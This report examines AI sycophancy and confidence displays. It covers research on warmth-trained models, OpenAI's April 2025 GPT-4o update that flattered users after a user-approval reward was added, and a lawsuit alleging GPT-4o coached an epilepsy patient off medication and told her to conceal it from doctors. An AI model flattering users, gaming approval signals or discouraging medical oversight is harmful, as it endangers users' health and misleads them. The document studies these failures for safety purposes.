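Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations:

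- **Any retraining might cause errors.** They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original to 13 points lower.
- **The models might have lost ability in general.** The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
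- **The training might have weakened their safeguards.** Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Warm answers were shorter.** After a correction for length, the average rise in errors was still 7 points.

They also told three of the original models to be warm through the system prompt, without retraining them. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than with retraining, but when the question included a false belief, the drop still reached 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. A company that builds a friendly product on someone else's model could therefore make it less accurate with a few lines of instructions.

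The definition of warmth may exaggerate how much friendliness reduces accuracy. It included validating language as well as empathy and informality, so the training may have taught the models to agree with people. A kind style without validation might reduce accuracy less. However, errors also rose on plain trivia questions, which contain no opinion to validate. Commercial developers use more elaborate training, which could preserve accuracy better.

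### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also make a model sycophantic unintentionally by training it on users' approval. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Suppose a reply correcting the user scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a reply agreeing with the user's mistake scores 0.4 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 70% of the reward and approval for 30%, the correction scores 0.85 and the agreeable reply 0.55. If those weights are swapped, the correction scores 0.65 and the agreeable reply 0.75, so training makes agreeable replies more common.

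Something like this probably happened to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update released on April 24 and 25 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

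OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good. Its safety tests focused on malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small trial with users also went well, but it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the good results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

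By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem in early use. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and on Monday began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

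OpenAI also committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to treating behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials go well. It gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for some updates. The commitment on blocking launches is the most important, because expert testers had noticed something wrong and the process let favourable ratings outweigh their concerns.

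Anthropic also examines sycophancy before release. The alignment assessment in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card covers it, along with sabotage and the model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Tests of user wellbeing measure something different, since a model could respond well to someone in crisis and still praise another user's bad business plan. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 did about as well on the wellbeing tests as Opus 4.8.

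Sycophancy evaluations should also measure how often the model contradicts users who are right, because a model that contradicted everyone would never count as sycophantic.

### The Wan lawsuit

On October 27, 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over her death in February. She had been taking 400 milligrams a day of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine. After Amazon told her she would lose her job, she worried that the drug affected her speech and would hurt her in interviews, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

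The parents allege that in January GPT-4o wrote a schedule that reduced her dose to zero in about 25 days. They also allege that it advised her not to tell her doctors and praised her for declining a blood test that could have revealed the drug's falling level. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that *The New York Times* reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. She described confusion and lost time that resembled her earlier seizures, and the chatbot allegedly told her "absolutely not to worry". In her last exchange, on February 11, it allegedly described a headache as part of her brain's recovery. She died around February 12, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

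These claims are unproven, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older model that is no longer available, that newer models are better at recognizing when someone needs urgent help, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. OpenAI had not answered in court at the time of the first reports.

If the account is accurate, Wan noticed warning signs, as a designer would want, and ChatGPT's reassurance gave her a reason to dismiss them when her doubts could have helped prevent the harm. But City News Service reports that ChatGPT reassured her in some of these exchanges, so a court would need to know how it responded in the others. The research on warm models makes the allegation more plausible, since their extra errors were most frequent when users were sad or mistaken. But as Business Standard points out, neither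 that research nor the *Science* experiments can prove that sycophancy caused her death.

The family's lawyers also argue that OpenAI knew how to prevent such advice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that under OpenAI's published rules, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The lawyers want an equally firm ban on prescription advice. A complete ban would block a lot of useful help, such as reminders to take the prescribed dose. A narrower rule against helping users plan to stop a prescribed drug without a doctor would cover what the family alleges and block much less useful help.

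### The commercial conflict

OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, before Wan began reducing her dose. *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on his suicide* (Duffy, 2025) reports that some users complained about errors and missed the older model's warmth, and that the company let paying subscribers return to GPT-4o. Without that decision, GPT-4o would probably not have been available in ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI removed it from the consumer product on February 13, the day after Wan is thought to have died.

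A company that makes its assistant more willing to disagree may therefore lose customers to one that flatters them. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct this and propose that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its April 2025 update is evidence that companies sometimes give up a popular feature, though the update had already reached the public. Lawsuits may give companies more reason to reduce flattery if courts hold developers responsible for bad advice.

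Warmth can make an assistant more useful, since people may not ask about an embarrassing symptom if they expect a cold reply, and correct advice does not help someone who rejects it. Suppose a blunt assistant is right 95% of the time and users follow 60% of its answers, while a warm one is right 88% of the time and users follow 80%. For every 100 questions, users of the warm assistant follow about 13 more right answers, but also about 7 more wrong ones. The warm assistant is better only if the harm from following a wrong answer is less than about twice the benefit from following a right one. That may be true for cooking, but probably not for epilepsy medicine.

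The argument also assumes that warmth makes people more willing to accept advice, and the *Science* experiments give it little support. Participants whose behaviour the AI criticized in a warm style were not measurably more willing to make amends than those it criticized in a neutral style. But every participant was required to read one reply about an imagined conflict, so the experiment could not measure whether a friendlier assistant would lead more people to ask for help.

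Developers may not have to choose between warmth and accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding both during training, or using examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. It is still unclear whether this would work. A developer could test it by repeating their experiment with such examples and checking whether the models still make more mistakes when the user is sad.

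## Showing users how confident the AI is

An answer's wording is weak evidence of how likely the answer is to be right, but the model's calculations often contain better evidence. Developers can turn that evidence into a number and show it as a percentage, a label, a highlight or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". A confidence display can fail at any of several steps. For the woman who asked ChatGPT about her painkillers, OpenAI would have had to estimate how likely the advice was to be right, check that such estimates usually match the facts, and show her the result in a form she understood. She would then have had to decide whether to call her doctor.

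### Where the number comes from

A language model gives every possible next token a probability as it writes. When a question has four options, a developer can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 100%. Free text is harder because the probability is split among phrasings that mean the same thing, such as "Take one pill" and "one pill is enough", so each phrasing can have a low probability even when the model is confident of the fact. The developer can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of the word "true".

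Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how many answers agree in meaning. If the model recommends one pill in seven of ten answers and two pills in the other three, the confidence in one pill is 70%. This takes about ten times as much computation as asking once, and a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it all ten times.

The easiest method is to have the model state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. This works even for a company that can't see inside the model it uses. But the model writes the percentage the way it writes any other text, so it may be imitating how people express confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found this method less accurate than reading the model's internal probabilities.

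Developers can also train a probe on the model's activations, much as Anthropic does for its filters, but with examples of right and wrong answers instead of harmful and harmless exchanges. Such a probe may fail on subjects its training examples did not cover.

### Checking the number

Model calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Researchers usually measure it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

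- ECE = the sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|.

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Here is a made-up example with 100 answers:

| Answers in the group | Average confidence | Share right | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 86% | 9 points | 4.5 points |
| 30 | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 points |
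| 20 | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 1.0 point |

The ECE is 10 percentage points, or 0.10, where 0 would be perfect. This model is overconfident in every group, but the ECE would be the same if it were underconfident by the same amounts.

A display can have a low ECE without being useful. The model in the example got 71 answers right, so if it showed "71%" beside every answer, its ECE would be zero, but users would learn nothing about which answers to doubt. Researchers also measure discrimination, often with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC in the example is about 0.70, and it would be 0.5 if every answer showed 71%.

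Calibration is much easier to fix than discrimination. A developer who finds that answers marked 95% are right 86% of the time can display 86% instead. Doing the same for the other groups would bring the ECE to zero for similar questions, but the AUC would stay at 0.70 because the answers would keep the same ranking.

### How people judge ordinary answers

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well a model's answers convey its internal confidence to readers. They showed 301 people questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants could not see the model's internal confidence. The researchers define the calibration gap as the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own, and the discrimination gap as the difference in how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

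| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People did only slightly better than guessing at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and they consistently overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimation. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and someone who expected their usual performance would have been too confident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because AUC depends only on how people rank the answers.

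In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than with short ones, and least confident with a bare statement of about nine words. The extra text did not help them judge the answers. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

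Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording. People were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers then simulated a model that expressed its uncertainty accurately by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, so it doesn't show how people would respond after using such a model for weeks.

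Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgement, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants could know that an answer was doubtful without knowing which of the other three was correct, and most knew too little about the subjects to work it out. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

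Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write more confidently than their internal probabilities warrant. Training on people's preferences may reward long, convincing explanations. A model that has already written an answer may also produce whatever text best fits it, which tends to be a defence of that answer. All three models are old, so the gaps may be different today, but the effect of length may last longer because it depends on how people read.

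### Percentages, labels and phrases

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran one of the first experiments on showing users an AI's confidence, before chatbots became common. In their first test, 72 people predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation, with help from an AI that was 84% accurate on such cases. Some participants saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

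The confidence scores helped people trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right, even if they had to hand over the decision without seeing its prediction. But better-calibrated trust alone was not enough to improve decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people also need knowledge the AI lacks, so they can do better when it is unsure.

A chatbot can express doubt in a sentence, but small changes in wording matter. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a study that used a simulated trivia task, measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives these results:

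| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

People relied on "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's". All the published shares are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences in the table mean little.

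In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. Answers that began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. Villavicencio and colleagues, who based their experiment partly on this one, report that the phrase reduced reliance on wrong answers more effectively than an impersonal statement of uncertainty.

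People disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though numbers look more precise than phrases. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 in March 2025. Most preferred percentages to labels. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

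Suppose the woman with the painkillers had seen "85% confident" beside the reply. If she thought this meant that 85% of the reply was accurate, she might have assumed that the dose was right and some minor detail was wrong. She would have had a better reason to call her doctor if she had read it as a 15% chance that the advice was wrong. A short explanation beside the number could prevent this confusion, if people read it.

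### What 1,000 users say they do

Warren and colleagues, from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. In the previous month, 81% said they had received false or inaccurate information from a chatbot. Nearly everyone said they checked answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did.

For health advice, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident. The share was 77% for legal matters, 72% for financial decisions and 42% for role-play and games. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check an answer, and people more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. This may be sensible, since an outside source can contradict the model, while the model's own rating may repeat its mistake. Respondents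 were describing their own behaviour, and they may check less often than they say.

### The experiment with 5,151 people

In June 2025 Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem, or a question about the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers they prepared were wrong. The wrong medical answer recommended starting at 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100.

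Some screenshots had no factuality indicator. The others showed a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

People could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong answers at 3.63. The choice of indicator made even less difference, accounting for about 0.2% to 0.4% of the variation in people's first ratings. Plain confidence labels produced the most trust and percentages the least, although the interviewees had mostly preferred percentages. More trust isn't necessarily better, since half the answers were wrong.

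People who saw a confidence indicator rated answers marked as high confidence slightly more accurate (3.77) than those marked as low confidence (3.62). The label affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was true. They also rated medical answers lower than other answers, regardless of the indicator.

Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer measurably affected trust, and correctness accounted for about 49% of the variation. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study that similarly found confidence scores affected trust much less than the accuracy people were told about or saw for themselves.

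People lost more trust in the chatbot after a wrong answer if the indicator had shown high confidence. Warren and colleagues compare this to algorithm aversion and suggest that developers should prefer cautious indicators. But high confidence had also raised people's initial trust ratings, so at least part of the larger drop may just be the loss of that extra trust.

The experiment has several limits. People saw a static screenshot and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to think hard about the indicator. Each person also saw only one conversation, so they couldn't learn whether the labels were reliable.

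More importantly, the researchers assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right, so users could not have used the indicators to tell right answers from wrong ones. This was a sound way to measure the effect of confidence itself, but the experiment can't show that an accurate indicator would fail.

If the effects of correctness and confidence simply add up, these results roughly suggest that an indicator that was always right would double the gap in perceived accuracy from about 0.15 to 0.30 points. Its effect on these ratings would still be small. The effect could be larger for people who have to act on the answer or have seen that the indicator can be trusted.

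### Accurate and misleading labels

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested people's decisions instead of their ratings. They had 184 people work through 20 difficult logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose one of five answers, saw the AI's answer with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The researchers scripted the AI to be right half the time. In a pilot, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

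Fregosi and colleagues call eight of their puzzles calibrated because the AI showed high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. In seven miscalibrated puzzles, it did the opposite. In the other five, it showed medium confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw calibrated advice, but by only 2 points after they saw miscalibrated advice.

Fregosi and colleagues report people's responses as odds, which convert into these percentages:

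| | High confidence shown | Low confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right and the person was wrong at first: person ended with the right answer | 65% | 14% |
| AI was wrong and the person was right at first: person ended with a wrong answer | 32% | 12% |

Miscalibrated labels made people worse at telling good advice from bad. With calibrated labels, people accepted 65% of the right advice they needed and were misled by wrong advice 12% of the time. With miscalibrated labels, those figures were 14% and 32%. People followed the miscalibrated labels even though the labels were wrong almost as often as they were right.

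The table also shows a drawback of the caution that Warren and colleagues recommend. When the AI was right but showed low confidence, people who needed its help mostly ignored it. A system that understates its confidence would avoid some confident errors but cause a lot of underreliance.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI showed high certainty. The AI's apparent certainty affected their confidence more than whether its advice was correct.

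The 20-point gain is a poor estimate of what a real display could achieve. The calibrated labels were perfect, because high confidence always meant a right answer. A real system can be well calibrated and still be wrong on one in ten answers marked 90%. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the result. Every answer had a label, so we can't tell how people would have done without one.

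### One score or many

A single percentage for a whole reply hides differences between its parts. The model might be almost certain which painkiller was in the photo and much less certain about the dose. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail helps. In their experiment with medical questions, each group of 48 people saw the AI's answers in one of four versions:

- **No uncertainty:** the answer alone.
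- **Whole answer:** one score that the model had stated for the full reply.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- **Words:** red highlights on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

The next table gives the results. Discrimination (d′) is calculated from the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that people followed, using the formula from signal detection theory.

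| Display | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination (d′) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | 64.8% |

None of the displays measurably improved accuracy, and the differences in discrimination could be due to chance. Highlighting words made people more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The lack of highlighting on most words may have reassured them, but a dose error may be in a single word that the model generated with high confidence.

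With the diagram of reasoning steps, the drawback was that people checked outside sources less. They clicked on links for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They did not agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues think participants used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. Both the diagram and the single score also made people less confident in their own answers.

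The displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers had estimated the scores, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that these differences reflect how developers would build such displays. They also left the scores uncorrected, although they can be overconfident, to test what current models would show. Better scores could improve the results. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more right answers.

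### When a confidence display helps

A confidence display can help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if its scores separate them better than users already do. This was probably true of the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested, whose internal confidence was a much better guide than readers' impressions. It wasn't true of the labels in Warren and colleagues' experiment, and the raw scores in Villavicencio and colleagues' study may have been too weak. Developers should therefore publish a display's AUC, which measures this separation, as well as its calibration error, for the kinds of questions their users ask.

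Users also need a better option when the AI's confidence is low. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right and marks 28 as low confidence, including 12 of its 20 mistakes. A user whose own guesses are right 40% of the time would still do better to follow the low-confidence answers, because 16 of the 28 (57%) are right. A user who can ask a pharmacist would catch 12 mistakes by checking the 28 marked answers, compared with an average of between five and six by checking 28 at random.

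But eight of the 72 high-confidence answers, or about 11%, would still be wrong. Someone who used to check everything and now checks only the marked answers would miss all eight. The display saves this person a lot of work, which may be worth the missed errors for trivia questions but not for questions about medication.

Users also have to give the number the right weight. Fregosi and colleagues discuss a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which an AI that overstated its confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy. This is plausible if people give accurate percentages too little weight. But to exaggerate by the right amount, a developer would have to know how much each user discounts the numbers, and anyone who took an exaggerated figure literally would rely on the AI too much. It seems safer to explain what the number means and show users how often past answers with that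 score were right.

Developers could also show a label only when confidence is low, since people may stop checking answers labeled as high-confidence. But users would probably learn to treat unlabeled answers as safe, so developers would still need to know how often those answers are wrong.

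## Sources, explanations and visible reasoning

Users who see a low confidence score know that an answer may be wrong, but not what is wrong with it. To find out, they need something to check, and AI products can offer links to sources, an explanation of the answer, or the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. Any of these can make even a wrong answer look more trustworthy, so they help users judge an answer only if they also make errors easier to find.

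### What a citation has to do

A citation helps a user catch a mistake only if the source exists and contains the information that settles the claim, and the user opens it and understands it. Suppose that 90% of the links beside wrong answers work, and 80% of those lead to a page that contradicts the answer. If users open 25% of the links and understand 80% of what they open, they will catch about 14% of the errors (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8). Repairing every broken link would raise this to 16%, but persuading users to open half the links would raise it to 29%.

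A language model can invent a reference because it writes a title and an author's name the same way it writes any other text. Products that search the web first and link to the pages they found largely avoid this, although a real page may still not support the sentence beside it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that courts in several jurisdictions have penalized lawyers for submitting AI-generated filings with invented citations. Most chatbot users, unlike lawyers, have no professional duty to check citations. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are fabricated or irrelevant. A bad citation can therefore mislead readers more than no citation would.

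The last step, understanding the source, depends partly on how much the user has to read. A link to a ten-page leaflet would have been little use to the woman with the painkillers, who was dizzy and in pain. It would have been much more useful to quote the one sentence about the maximum dose beside the answer, in a language she reads easily. A fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, summarized in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, used a similar design. Participants saw a claim and the AI's verdict, and could click to reveal two passages of evidence. According to the summary, accessible evidence played a central role. The two kinds of written explanation did not differ significantly in how useful participants found them.

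### An experiment on sources and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. In the first round, ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong 13 times, and people ultimately agreed with it in nine of those cases. Over two rounds, people gave the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, seven of them after checking sources. In four other cases, they checked sources and still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

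The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They had help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves, and they did not learn whether their answers were right.

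The last two columns of this table follow from the first two. The final column assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Score in the experiment | Score if the AI were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
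| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Sources led people to follow more of the AI's correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones, while explanations led them to follow more of both. With sources alone, people followed 68.2% of wrong answers. Adding an explanation raised this to 76.9%, reversing most of the reduction that sources had produced.

Even with sources, people did little better than a coin toss. This is partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, which also explains why participants followed wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw no sources. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would score best if they saw both sources and an explanation, because they would follow more right answers. A developer would still have reason to leave out the explanation if following a wrong answer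 could do serious harm.

People opened at least one link in only 22% to 28% of the cases where they could. If the links affected only those who opened them, people must have followed wrong answers about 36 percentage points less often in those cases (10 ÷ 0.28). The sources were probably very useful to people who read them, but the low opening rate limited the overall benefit. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment with medical questions, people without uncertainty scores clicked on links for 56% of questions, so the rate varies a lot with the task. Neither figure measures how often people open links in everyday use.

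The links were also unusually good. They came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, in the summer of 2024, and Kim and colleagues found that all of them led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. This included the links given with wrong answers, so a linked page could contradict the answer it accompanied. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer because of such a conflict. Links to pages that repeat the AI's error would not reveal a conflict.

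Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers also contained a contradiction. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People were more accurate with these three explanations than with consistent explanations of wrong answers, though with so few questions, other differences between the questions may account for some of the effect. Developers can't rely on contradictions to alert users to errors, because a model that contradicts itself less often may still give wrong answers.

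### Why explanations also make wrong answers more convincing

Researchers found this problem before chatbots were common. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes three experiments, including the one with law school questions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. In the other two, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. The 1,626 participants had help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The explanations highlighted the words in a review that supported a judgement, or gave a short written argument for the law school questions.

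People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations added no significant benefit beyond showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Earlier experiments seemed more favourable to explanations because the AI was much more accurate than the people, so people scored higher when they followed it more often. In one study of fake hotel reviews that Bansal and colleagues discuss, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

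An explanation can be a poor guide to whether an answer is right, because a language model can usually produce an argument for either answer. Kim and colleagues prepared their experiment by asking ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and also why the wrong answer was correct. When there were no links, participants rated how well Theta had justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers with explanations and 5.51 for wrong ones. Without explanations, the ratings were below 3. The explanations greatly improved people's opinion of the answers but barely helped them tell which were right.

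When Theta gave a wrong answer without links, adding an explanation also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without helping people evaluate it, whereas a source makes the answer easier to check.

One possible remedy is to explain the alternative judgement as well. In a pilot test, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words in a review that supported each of two possible judgements. This increased reliance on wrong advice less than highlighting only the words that supported the AI's judgement, but it led to worse results overall. They then tried explaining the alternative only when the AI's confidence was low, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

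### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. If so, people may reasonably decide to follow the AI without checking.

They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Mazes suit the question because checking whether a proposed route crosses a wall is much easier than finding a route. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. In harder mazes, people who got an explanation followed fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to understand, and when a correct answer earned more money.

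Suppose a right answer is worth $10 to a user and the AI is right 80% of the time. The user can raise the chance of a right answer to 95% by doing the task without the AI, by working through a long explanation, or by reading a short quotation from a source. The table gives the effort for each option in dollars.

| What the user does | Chance of being right | Cost of effort | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
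| Follows the AI | 80% | $0 | $8.00 |
| Does the task alone | 95% | $3.00 | $6.50 |
| Checks a long explanation | 95% | $2.50 | $7.00 |
| Checks a short quotation | 95% | $0.50 | $9.00 |

Checking is worthwhile if it costs less than the improvement in accuracy multiplied by the value of a right answer:

- Cost of checking < (accuracy after checking − AI's accuracy) × value of a right answer.

The limit here is $1.50 (15% of $10), so the user should read the quotation but not the long explanation. If a right answer were worth $50, the limit would be $7.50, and even the long explanation would be worth checking.

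The same formula shows why people may check less as AI improves. If the AI were right 92% of the time, checking would add only three percentage points, worth 30 cents, and even reading the quotation would take more effort than that is worth. Following every answer would be sensible, although 8% would still be wrong. Users who overestimate the AI will stop checking too early. For example, someone who believes the AI in the table is right 95% of the time would see no benefit in reading the quotation.

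Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in their study, and a person who looks closely at a maze can recognize a wrong route. A layperson can't check an explanation of drug interactions as easily, even if it is short. This is one reason to expect a link to a reliable source to help more than a simpler explanation.

### Automatic fact-checking

A product can further reduce the user's effort by checking the answer automatically. A checker can pick out the factual claims in a text, look for evidence on each one and mark it as supported or contradicted. The user then only has to examine the marked claims.

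*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes how 22 people used an automatic checker alongside manual tools to check articles based on data. Thirteen people let the AI make the first assessment and then decided for themselves, which was the most common pattern. Twelve trusted the AI more when different checks agreed and less when they conflicted, and six trusted it more when they could see how it had reached its verdict.

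As with overlapping filters, a checker's agreement with the chatbot means little if both use the same model or rely on the same unreliable web page. A search may also find nothing about a true claim, so the product should distinguish "no evidence found" from "contradicted". If it had marked the doctor's instructions to the woman with the painkillers as "no evidence found", that would have been no reason for her to ignore them.

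### Showing the model's reasoning

Many products show users some version of the model's reasoning. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested its effect on 68 people. Each person saw six answers to factual questions, three with sound reasoning and three with a deliberate error in the reasoning. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. It appeared at once, after a delay, or when the participant clicked a button.

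People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of answers with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% when the model sounded certain and 84% when it sounded unsure. One sentence about certainty therefore made a slightly larger difference than a flaw in the reasoning. How the reasoning appeared had no significant effect.

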